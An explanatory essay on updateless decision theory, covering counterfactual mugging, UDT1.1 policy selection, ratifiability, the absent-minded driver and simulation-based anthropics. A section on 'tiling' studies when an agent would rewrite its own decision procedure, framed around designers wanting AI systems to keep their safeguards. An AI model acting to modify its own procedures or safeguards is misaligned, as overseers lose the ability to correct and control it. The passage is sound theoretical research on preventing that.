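In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister writes the probability in step 3 as M(X, Y, E). For any X and Y, these probabilities must add up to 1. McAllister points out that M does not need complete access to the world programs' code, as long as it can estimate how their histories depend on what S returns. Dai left open how M should work, including how it should handle outputs that S will not return.

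S never updates its probabilities on X in the usual way. If some of the world programs never call S with input X and don't otherwise depend on its output for X, they add the same amount to the total for every possible output, so S can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

Choosing the whole policy at once often makes no practical difference. In one of Dai's examples, balls are drawn from an urn with five red and five white ones, and before each draw S must give a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The best policy is to give the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An ordinary Bayesian agent would give the same figures. What S predicts after a red ball has no effect on the runs that begin with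 a white one, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring those runs.

### Counterfactual mugging

In other problems, what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens to it after another. Vladimir Nesov published the standard example, counterfactual mugging, in 2009. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices very reliably, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows all this and must decide whether to pay after Omega tells it that the coin landed heads.

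Dai models the problem with a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, the two possible outputs for the input "heads" score as follows:

Pay: ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050

Refuse: ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100

UDT1 therefore pays. It gives the tails branch the same weight as before the toss, even though its input shows that the coin landed heads. Because the two branches have equal weight, paying is better whenever it raises the probability of receiving the $10,000 in the tails branch by more than one percentage point, so Omega's predictions don't need to be perfect.

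CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay once they know the coin landed heads, because paying would lose $100 and gain nothing. EDT's reason for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem does not apply here, since the agent already knows which branch it is in and its choice is no longer good news about anything. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an evidential agent would agree to pay if it could commit at any time before learning how the coin landed. A causal agent would agree only before Omega had examined it, since a later commitment could not affect the prediction.

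An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. The agent watches several practice tosses before the real one, on which it pays $10 after heads or may win $100 after tails. If ten practice tosses all land heads, the probability of heads on the real toss is 11/12.

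If Omega bases its payment on what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, the agent should pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads it is not, so the agent should refuse. Omega might instead pay out with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. Seeing ten heads then doesn't change how much the agent's willingness to pay is worth after tails, so the agent should pay. The updateless agent therefore takes the practice tosses into account if and only if Omega's prediction depends on them.

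### Two inputs that need different outputs

UDT1 succeeds in counterfactual mugging because only one of its outputs matters, the one for "heads". In 2010 Dai found a simple problem in which two outputs matter. Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise neither gets anything.

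To score A, the copy that receives input 1 needs the probability r that the same algorithm returns B for input 2. If the output for 1 carries no information about the output for 2, A is worth $10 × r and B is worth $10 × (1 − r). UDT1 cannot choose between them without r, which is a forecast of its own behaviour.

Dai considers whether M could avoid the forecast by linking the two outputs. Suppose that returning A for 1 implies returning A for 2. By symmetry, B for 1 implies B for 2, so both options are worth nothing, although the agent could have earned $10. Suppose instead that A for 1 implies B for 2, and B for 1 implies A for 2. Both options are then worth $10, so the algorithm might as well choose A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

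Some versions of M do give the right result. Suppose M predicts that S will return B for 2 whatever it returns for 1, and A for 1 whatever it returns for 2. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both predictions come true. But whoever wrote this M had already worked out a good policy and put it into the algorithm as a belief.

Even a correct forecast can lead to a poor result. In a version with different payoffs, each copy gets $10 if both choose B, $1 if both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. If M predicts that the other copy will choose A, then A is worth $1 and B is worth nothing, so each copy chooses A and the predictions are correct. "Both A" is stable input by input, because each output is best given the other, but each copy gets $1 when it could have had $10. If s is the predicted probability that the other copy chooses B, then B is worth $10 × s and A is worth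 $1 × (1 − s), so UDT1 chooses B only when s is above 1/11. As with the Nice Demon, the agent's final choice depends on the probabilities it starts with.

Demski and colleagues describe a similar trap for one agent at two times. The agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then presses one again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably presses red on the other occasion, it should press red. They add that if the two occasions looked identical, UDT1 would press green both times, because the algorithm would have a single input and its output for that input would determine both presses.

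### UDT1.1

Dai's revision, UDT1.1, scores complete policies. Let f be a mapping that gives an output for every possible input. M now has two arguments, so that M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if the algorithm implemented f. U(E) is the utility of those histories, as before. The expected utility of f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible E. The procedure is:

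1. Calculate EU(f) for every mapping f that the algorithm might implement.
2. Keep the mapping with the highest score, f*.
3. On receiving an input X, return f*(X).

McAllister observes that the first two steps do not depend on any input. Once the algorithm has stored f*, it only has to look up the entry for whatever it observes. With two inputs and two outputs there are four mappings:

| Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Payoff in Dai's problem | Payoff in the variant |
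|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 | $1 |
| A | B | $10 | $0 |
| B | A | $10 | $0 |
| B | B | $0 | $10 |

In the variant, UDT1.1 picks the last row and so avoids the trap at "both A". In Dai's original problem, the middle two rows are tied, but the copies break the tie the same way because they run the same code. If both choose the second row, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. Dai noted that this solution is straightforward only when all the agents have the same code and preferences.

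UDT1.1 needs only one pass through the list of mappings. It scores each mapping f by supposing that the algorithm implements f wherever it runs and wherever someone else models it, so the score already includes everyone's response to f. No step requires the probability that the agent will choose f, and the final choice doesn't change any score. A causal reasoner in Damascus, by contrast, has to recalculate whenever he changes his mind.

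UDT1.1's single pass can take a long time. With two outputs and n inputs there are 2ⁿ mappings, which is over a billion for 30 inputs. If the input is a record of ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the number of mappings has 309 digits. UDT1 does far less work because it compares only the two outputs available for the input it has received, but it then has to estimate what it would do on every other input. Demski and colleagues regard UDT1.1 as unrealistic because of the computation it requires, since a capable agent has to do some of its thinking when it reaches a situation.

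### The best policy compared with the best reply

The updateless score of a policy p is V(p, p), and the policy with the highest score is called ex ante optimal. Mixed policies can be scored the same way if an output can be an instruction to toss a coin with a given bias. An agent looking for a ratifiable policy instead has to solve for a p that is a best reply to itself.

In Newcomb's problem, V(p, p) rises with the probability of one-boxing, so the updateless agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, whereas the ratifiable policy yields $1,000.

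The two methods can also give different mixtures. Take the Damascus problem with survival worth 100, the journey costing 10, and a Death who copies the man's probabilities but tosses a separate coin. With q and p as probabilities of going to Aleppo,

V(q, p) = q(90 − 100p) + (1 − q) × 100p.

Setting q equal to p gives

V(p, p) = 190p − 200p².

The slope of this curve is 190 − 400p, so the peak is at p = 0.475, where the policy is worth 45.125. The ratifiable policy, p = 0.45, is worth 45.

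The optimal policy is not ratifiable. If Death goes to Aleppo 47.5% of the time, staying in Damascus is worth 47.5 and going to Aleppo only 42.5. The man could gain 2.375 by always staying if Death's probabilities did not change. The updateless calculation also includes the benefit of changing those probabilities, which a best reply treats as fixed. At p = 0.45 the man is in Damascus more often than in Aleppo, so he gains if Death goes to Aleppo slightly more often. That happens only if he goes there slightly more often himself, and up to p = 0.475 he gains more from the change in Death's probabilities than he loses by going.

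Counterfactual mugging has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Let q be the probability of paying after heads and p the probability that Omega foresaw. By the agent's beliefs before the toss,

V(q, p) = 100 − 50q + 5,000p.

Paying reduces the total whatever Omega has predicted, so refusing is the only ratifiable policy. When Omega's prediction matches the agent's policy, V(p, p) is 100 + 4,950p, which is highest when the agent is certain to pay.

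| Problem | Ratifiable policy | Value | Ex ante optimal policy | Value | Possible gain from departing from the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Two-box | $1,000 | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | Aleppo 45% of the time | 45 | Aleppo 47.5% of the time | 45.125 | 2.375 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | $100 | Pay | $5,050 | $50 |

The last column gives the gain from switching to the best reply with the forecast held fixed. An updateless agent ignores this gain because, if it would switch, others would have foreseen that.

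In Weatherson's game of announcing Up or Down, an updateless player compares policies by their average payoff over the whole game. It therefore always announces Up when the prize for fooling the demon after heads is 400, and announces Down after tails when the prize is 50. The other rules lead to the same choices whatever the prize.

An ex ante optimal policy can exist even when no policy is ratifiable. A finite list of mappings always has at least one best entry. If Death foresees how the man's coin will land, no policy is ratifiable, but V(p, p) is −10p, so the man does best by staying in Damascus. If he must pay 1 to toss a coin, again no policy is ratifiable, but his optimum is still a 47.5% chance of going to Aleppo, now worth 44.125.

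The guarantee of a best policy can fail when there are infinitely many policies and the predictor's response jumps. Halpern's predictor puts $1,000 in the red box if it foresees any randomising, and otherwise puts it in the box that the agent will not choose. An agent that takes the red box with probability p then averages $1,000 × p for any p strictly between 0 and 1, but gets nothing at p = 1. It can get as close to $1,000 as it likes, so every policy has a better one. The same jump prevents both a fixed point and a maximum here, but any finite list of policies has a maximum. If an updateless agent could set its probability only in steps of one percentage point, it would take the red box with probability 99% and average $990.

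### Whether an updateless agent would rewrite itself

An agent that follows CDT and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor has a reason to become a one-boxer before the predictor studies it, and would rewrite its own decision procedure to do so if it could. Demski and colleagues ask when an updateless agent would not want to rewrite its decision procedure. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it. Their interest is partly practical, because a designer who gives an AI system safeguards wants the system to keep them. Demski also uses tiling to test theories of rationality. *Seeking Collaborators* describes it as a severe requirement that, if one accepts it, rules out many otherwise attractive theories.

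In their model, some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to give certain responses to other observations. Each has a lookalike, an ordinary action that appears the same from outside but modifies nothing. If an agent's policy is to rewire itself on Monday so that it will pay a debt on Tuesday, the corresponding "effective" policy is to pretend to rewire itself on Monday and still pay on Tuesday. The model requires every policy to have exactly one effective policy, which excludes endless loops of modification.

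The theorem for UDT1.1 needs one further assumption, Policy Fairness, under which two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. This excludes worlds where agents are punished for how they think rather than for what they do. Under this assumption, any policy that includes self-modification has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which includes none. No self-modifying policy can therefore be strictly better than every ordinary one, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

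Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT1.1 chooses every future response in one calculation, so the agent doesn't have to trust itself at other times. They would like a theorem for agents that cannot foresee exactly what they will do later. UDT1 comes closer because it considers one response at a time, but it can fall into coordination traps.

The two buttons show how a trap gives an agent a reason to modify itself. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it will press red on the second occasion. Pressing red the first time is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, and pressing green is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1. If it could press green and also rewire itself to press green the second time, it would get $10, so UDT1 would choose to rewire itself.

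A second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action it prescribes, taken separately, must also look at least as good as the action the actual policy prescribes. The agent that expects to press red violates this assumption, because "green both times" is the better policy but pressing green looks worse. Given Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness, UDT1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The three researchers call the coordination assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it nearly amounts to assuming that the agent approves of its own decisions.

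The third theorem makes the agent do more of the reasoning. Consider a self-modifying action now that would force a particular response later. The argument goes through five assumptions:

1. Limited Self-Modification: each such action changes exactly one response to another observation and does not trigger further modifications.
2. Fine-Grained Fairness: the action is worth the same as its lookalike, on the supposition that the agent would give the forced response later anyway. It is therefore worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and a response later.
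3. Faith in Joint Argmax: if the agent supposes only that its later response will be the one from the best combination, without knowing which response that is, it expects to do at least as well as it would with the best combination spelled out.
4. Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself is also the one from the best combination.
5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT1 later, so it already expects the response that looks best by itself.

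By the last step, the best ordinary action now is worth at least as much as the self-modifying one, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. The agent must know what kind of reasoner it will be, but not what it will later do, which is a much weaker requirement than the self-prediction that Skyrms's deliberator needs.

The third assumption is still very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and apparently unreviewed manuscript, claims to weaken it by allowing an error that shrinks as the agent learns. Demski and colleagues present all the theorems as sketches, and they concede that a realistic theorem would have to cover agents that have not worked out all the consequences of their beliefs.

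Tiling gives a designer a reason to prefer UDT to CDT, as long as the fairness assumption holds. It has less force for a causal theorist, who can hold that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational. On that view, becoming a one-boxer is worthwhile, even though a one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind for no good reason.

### Choosing an act that is known to be worse

An agent that has just seen heads and hands Omega $100 knows it will get nothing in return, whereas a one-boxer does not know what is in the opaque box. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill (2019) objects that no plausible theory recommends knowingly giving up money for nothing. He argues that when there is no uncertainty, an agent should do whatever has the highest payoff. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, is a close relative of UDT that evaluates the possible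 outputs of the agent's decision procedure.

He illustrates this with two open boxes. The agent can see a live bomb in the left box and will burn to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor tried to predict the agent's choice. If she predicted that it would take the right box, she put a bomb in the left one. Otherwise, she left both boxes empty. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. Which box should the agent take?

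Suppose the agent values not burning to death at D dollars. An agent whose policy is to take the left box even when it sees a bomb will almost always find that box empty and pay nothing, so its expected loss is D / 10²⁴. An agent whose policy is to take the right box when it sees a bomb will almost always see one, and loses almost exactly $100. Given the agent's prior beliefs, the first policy is better unless D is above about 10²⁶, so an updateless agent that places any ordinary value on its life will take the left box even when it sees a bomb, and burn. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, also concludes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that their account is wrong.

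Ordinary threats raise the same issue on a smaller scale. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so CDT recommends letting it go. But if Bob can foresee this, the threat doesn't deter him. UDT recommends following through if people rarely steal from someone who does, because Alice would then seldom have to carry out the threat.

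One reply to MacAskill is that agents who would take the left box almost never see a bomb. About one in a trillion trillion burns, and the rest each save $100. That is a good reason to want the policy, but it is less clear that it gives an agent who sees the bomb, and already knows it is the exception, a reason to take the left box.

Another reply is that the agent does not know which situation it is in. If the predictor simulates the agent in detail, an agent that seems to see a bomb may be the simulation, and its choice may still determine what goes in the box. In counterfactual mugging, let t be the agent's probability of being Omega's simulation. Paying then gains $10,000 × t and costs $100 × (1 − t), so even a causal agent should pay if t is above about 1%, provided it cares about the money its original will receive. LessWrong accepts that CDT and EDT can reach UDT's answer in this way.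 But this reply changes the example, because the agent no longer knows that the act is worse. It also does not apply if the predictor works from, say, a psychological profile.

*Another attempt to explain UDT* makes the bolder claim that an agent can act as if there were no fact about which of its copies it is. Its decision then affects both the heads world and the tails world, which have equal weight, and paying is better overall. Demski and colleagues similarly compare UDT to a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of all the agent's possible selves. Paying is not a sacrifice for an agent that cares about every branch, but someone who cares only about the money they will actually have can reject the comparison without making a reasoning error.

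The disagreement is partly about what a decision theory is for. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* insists that such theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A commenter replies that this settles the argument by definition. Dai did start from the question of how to program an AI, and for someone writing S there is little to dispute, because the code that pays after heads is the one that earns $5,050 on average.

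UDT can also be read as a theory of commitment. Everyone in the dispute can agree that an agent who gets the chance before the toss should bind itself to pay Omega. An updateless agent behaves as though it had already made every such commitment it would have wanted to make, even for situations it had never thought about. In 2010, the philosopher Christopher Meacham discussed a similar rule, that one should do what one would have bound oneself to do. On this reading, a causal theorist can grant that taking the left box is the worse act but belongs to the better policy.

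This removes much of the conflict, but an agent that never made the commitment can still ask why it should keep it. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth $4,950. After heads, if the agent is free to reconsider, its only reason to pay is that it would have promised to earlier. That seems a weak reason to accept something as bad as burning to death. The commitment reading works best for agents that have bound themselves, or whose designers built them to behave this way.

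The agent's choice also depends on which beliefs it uses to decide what it would have committed to. If its starting beliefs were poor and it never revises them, it will keep acting on commitments that only a badly informed agent would make. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* acknowledges that UDT, in some senses, does not learn, and describes attempts to let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence. Such an agent might correct a mistaken belief about how often Omega's coins land heads and still pay after seeing one land heads. If it went further and considered only the worlds where this coin landed heads, it would refuse to pay, as CDT and EDT do.

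## The absent-minded driver: when the best policy is also ratifiable

In Newcomb's problem, Damascus and counterfactual mugging, an agent that follows the ex ante optimal policy could gain by departing from it if everyone else's response stayed fixed. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes the absent-minded driver, a problem with no predictor. The driver's best plan is ratifiable, although the driver also seems able to gain by departing from it. The reason it is ratifiable suggests a way for a causal theorist to take one box.

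### Two exits that look the same

A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. To get home he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he is so absent-minded that when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He therefore has to follow the same policy at both.

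Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. He does better with a coin. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he leaves at the first with probability 1 − p, leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is

V(p, p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the peak is at p = 2/3, where the policy is worth 4/3. An updateless driver would choose this policy. In a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai gives his algorithm a random string as input at each exit, and it returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings.

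LessWrong's *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that there is no Omega to predict the driver's choice, so he causes any trouble he has. He reasons the same way at both exits, so his choice at one is evidence about his choice at the other, and his self at the other exit takes the predictor's place.

### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose the driver has no coin and plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than continuing to the motel. He now wants to change his plan, even though he wants the same things as before and has learned nothing new, since he always knew he would reach an exit. But if he decides to exit, he must be at the first exit, because he would never have driven past it, and so he should continue. Each choice gives him a reason to switch to the other,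 as it does for the man in Damascus.

A coin does not obviously help. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he should be 3/5 sure that he is at the first. Let α be this probability. Piccione and Rubinstein suppose that he can now choose a new p for the rest of the trip, which is worth

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With α = 3/5, this expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. But if he had followed p = 1/3 from the start, he would have averaged only 1. The only policy he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19, less than the best plan.

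### Holding the other exit fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. On their account, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. He must take his behaviour at the other exit as given, although he knows that he will reason in the same way at both. They test a policy p as follows:

1. Suppose that the driver continues with probability p at the other exit.
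2. Let him believe that he is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + p), since he reaches the second exit p times for every time he reaches the first.
3. Work out whether he would gain by doing something other than p at this exit alone.

At the first exit, continuing takes him to the second, which is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p, while exiting is worth nothing. At the second exit, continuing costs him 3, the difference between home and the motel. His expected gain from continuing is therefore

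[(4 − 3p) − 3p] / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p).

If p is below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. At p = 2/3, continuing and exiting are each worth 8/5. The best plan is therefore the only ratifiable policy.

The numerator, 4 − 6p, is also the slope of V(p, p). A small increase in p changes what the driver does at both exits, so it changes his average payoff by the effect at the first exit plus p times the effect at the second, since p is his chance of getting there. The calculation on the road adds up the same two weighted effects and divides by 1 + p, the average number of exits he reaches. The two weighted effects cancel at the peak of V(p, p), so both calculations give zero there.

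Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) adds that a CDT equilibrium exists in any game with imperfect recall. The algorithms in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also use this approach, combining CDT with compatible beliefs to deal with absent-mindedness.

Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to treat a change of mind as a single event, when he may soon face an identical choice. If he expects his new policy to carry over to the next exit, then 4/9 is the consistent choice. But a driver who could control his later behaviour could do much better by driving on and binding himself to take the next exit, which would get him home every time. It seems arbitrary to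 let him control his behaviour at the next exit only if he does the same thing at this one.

Their complaint about randomising is stronger. A driver without a coin has no ratifiable policy, because he gains 4 by continuing if he expects to exit, and gains 1 by exiting if he expects to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that such cases are still interesting, since a theory of rational choice should apply to whatever options an agent has. The updateless driver avoids the problem because he only compares the payoffs of the two policies, 0 for always exiting and 1 for always continuing, and so he continues.

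### Three ratifiable policies

Now suppose that the first exit is worth 7, the second 0 and the end of the highway 22. The average payoff becomes

V(p, p) = 7(1 − p) + 22p² = 7 − 7p + 22p²,

and the gain from continuing at one exit, with the other held fixed, is (44p − 7)/(1 + p). Three policies are ratifiable:

| Chance of continuing | Gain from continuing | Best choice at this exit | Average payoff |
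|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | Exit | 7 |
| 7/44 (about 0.16) | 0 | Either | About 6.4 |
| 1 | 18.5 | Continue | 22 |

A driver who always exits is sure that he is at the first exit. He also expects that if he drove on, he would take the second exit and get nothing. So he exits and gets 7, and none of his beliefs is false. He never finds out that someone with a different policy would have got 22.

No policy has a lower average payoff than the mix. It passes the test because the slope of V(p, p) is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. The policy p = 0 also passes, because the slope there is negative and the driver cannot make p any lower. In problems of this kind the best policy is always ratifiable, but a ratifiable policy can be the worst one available. To choose between the three ratifiable policies, the driver has to compare their average payoffs, which an updateless agent does from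 the start.

Dai makes the same general point, and asks why the driver shouldn't just remember the best plan at each exit, or work it out again. Piccione and Rubinstein quote Aumann and his colleagues as saying that because the driver is absent-minded, he can coordinate with himself only at the planning stage. That is a reasonable answer for a driver who sets out with a plan, but it means the choice between 7 and 22 is made at the planning stage and the test on the road only confirms it. A driver who never made a plan still knows the payoffs at the exit, so he could calculate V(p, p) there. Updateless theorists and their critics disagree about whether he should then act on it.

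### What the driver should believe

The result depends on the driver assigning probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first exit. Philosophers dispute this probability because they disagree about a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget any earlier awakening. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" say 1/3, because in the long run only a third of awakenings follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake up and so has learned nothing about the coin.

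The figure of 1/(1 + p) is the thirder's answer for the probability that the driver is at the first exit. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, defends the halfer's answer. The driver always knew that he would reach an exit, so he should still give probability p to the coin sending him past the first one. He should then split that p equally between being at the first exit and being at the second. This makes the probability that he is at the first exit 1 − p/2, which is 2/3 for the best plan, compared with the thirder's 3/5.

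Schwarz's main argument is that this belief keeps the driver's valuation steady. On the halfer's probabilities, a driver who assumes he will do the same at both exits values the trip at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar. The thirder values the best plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 when he reaches an exit. Schwarz thinks someone could exploit this change by buying a coin from the thirder and selling it back at a higher price. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without new information. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz also thinks the driver's valuation changes, but argues that this gives the driver no real reason to abandon his plan.

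Halfers can lose money too. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, an agent reaches a place once if a fair coin lands one way and twice if it lands the other. On each visit, it can take a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one visit and loses $1 if there are two. A halfer thinks the chances are even and always accepts. It wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, so it loses 45 cents on average.

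Neither belief is enough to settle what the driver should do, because the answer also depends on his decision theory. A causal driver holds the other exit fixed. An evidential driver assumes that whatever he does here he also does there. For the original payoffs, the chances of continuing that they settle on are:

| | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.667 | 0.743 |
| EDT | 0.528 | 0.667 |

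Two of the four combinations, thirding with CDT and halfing with EDT, give the best plan. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study generalised versions of both in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. Thirding gives a trip that reaches both exits twice the weight of one that ends at the first. This works with CDT, which counts only each decision's own effects. EDT already counts what happens at both exits for each decision, so an evidential thirder counts the longer trips twice. A causal halfer gives the longer trips too little weight. When he expects to follow the best plan, exiting is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, but continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so he prefers to continue.

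Another of Schwarz's objections is that Aumann and his colleagues' test does not rank the policies that fail it, so it cannot be used to work out how much a driver without the right coin should pay for a fair one. He also claims that no policy passes if the first exit is worth 1, but p = 1/2 does. His more serious objection is that the test leaves a driver who expects to continue with probability 2/3 indifferent between all his options. Schwarz asks how the driver could then be sure he would choose 2/3 again. The same question applies to most mixed ratifiable policies, including the one in Damascus.

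### The agent as a simulation

The driver's best plan is ratifiable because he might be at either exit, and so takes account of what his choice does at both. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy affects the prediction as well as the choice, but a causal agent ignores the effect on the prediction because it is sure that it is the person standing in front of the boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines what happens if the agent thinks it might instead be a simulation that the predictor is running to make its forecast, a possibility also raised in one reply to MacAskill's bomb case.

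Suppose that the agent thinks this is 50% likely. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends it, provided that the simulation cares about the real agent's money.

The same idea makes the ex ante optimal policy for Damascus ratifiable. Let survival be worth 100 and the journey to Aleppo −10, and let p be the man's probability of going. Suppose that Death goes wherever a simulated copy of the man goes, and that the copy tosses its own coin. If the man is real, going to Aleppo rather than staying gains him 90 − 200p. If he is the copy, going sends Death to Aleppo, which gains the real man 100 − 200p. If he gives each possibility a probability of one half, the expected gain from going is (190 −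 400p)/2. He is therefore indifferent at p = 0.475, the ex ante optimum. If he were sure he was real, he would be indifferent at p = 0.45.

When the predictor is unreliable, the dispute over Sleeping Beauty returns. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a fair coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads, so it is right 75% of the time. A thirder assigns a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4. Both should take one box here, but they can disagree if the predictor simulates the agent much less often. A causal thirder one-boxes if the accuracy is above 50.05%, the same threshold as for EDT, while a causal halfer one-boxes only above about 50.1%.

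### From copies to other responders

Many responders are not exact copies. Cooper and colleagues therefore let each part of the environment that depends on the agent follow a policy F(p), where p is the agent's own policy and F can be almost any function. They assume that the agent has a single policy, which cannot vary with its observations, and that once all the policies are fixed, everyone randomises independently. They then look for beliefs about the agent's location that make the ex ante optimal policy acceptable to CDT. How they do this depends on F:

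- If F is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients, a responder who runs the agent a fixed number of times and reacts to the results would behave in exactly this way. The agent can then apply thirding to all the runs.
- If F is merely continuous, a series of such models can come as close to it as one likes, and the ex ante optimal policies of the models approach those of the real problem.
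- If F is differentiable, so that it has a slope everywhere, the agent can use a model that matches F only near its own policy. Alternatively, it can assign probabilities to being each responder directly, without supposing that anyone runs a simulation. Both methods make the same policies ratifiable.

In their main example, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora must each cooperate or defect. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and decides twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

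F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if she simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion and then did what the majority of the simulations did with probability 5/6, and the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation. If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two in her group disagree and Theodora cooperates on the other occasion, so cooperating is worth 4F(p)p(1 − p) on average. The two effects balance when

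(6/7) × 4F(p)p(1 − p) = (1/7) × 2,

which holds at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. Certain defection is ratifiable too, because if all the simulations defect, no single one can change the majority.

Dorothea's average payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². It is highest at p ≈ 0.88, about 2.19, and lowest at p ≈ 0.36, about 1.68. Certain defection yields about 2.08. As with the driver's second set of payoffs, the best and worst policies are both ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy is ratifiable under this method exactly when the slope of the ex ante payoff is zero or negative in the direction of every act. This condition holds at the best policy but can also hold at others, so a causal agent with the right beliefs may follow the best policy but need not.

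The method fails if responders do not randomise independently. If Death foresees how the man's coin will land, the man's best policy is to stay in Damascus. But suppose he expects to stay. If he is the real man, Death is in Damascus, and going to Aleppo would gain him 90. If he is the simulation, going would send Death to the wrong city and gain the real man 100. CDT recommends going in either case, so no belief about which he is can make staying ratifiable.

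Sudden jumps in F are the other obstacle. Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always reconcile CDT with the ex ante optimal policy. Their methods all require F to be continuous, so they don't cover Nozick's predictor, who leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises at all.

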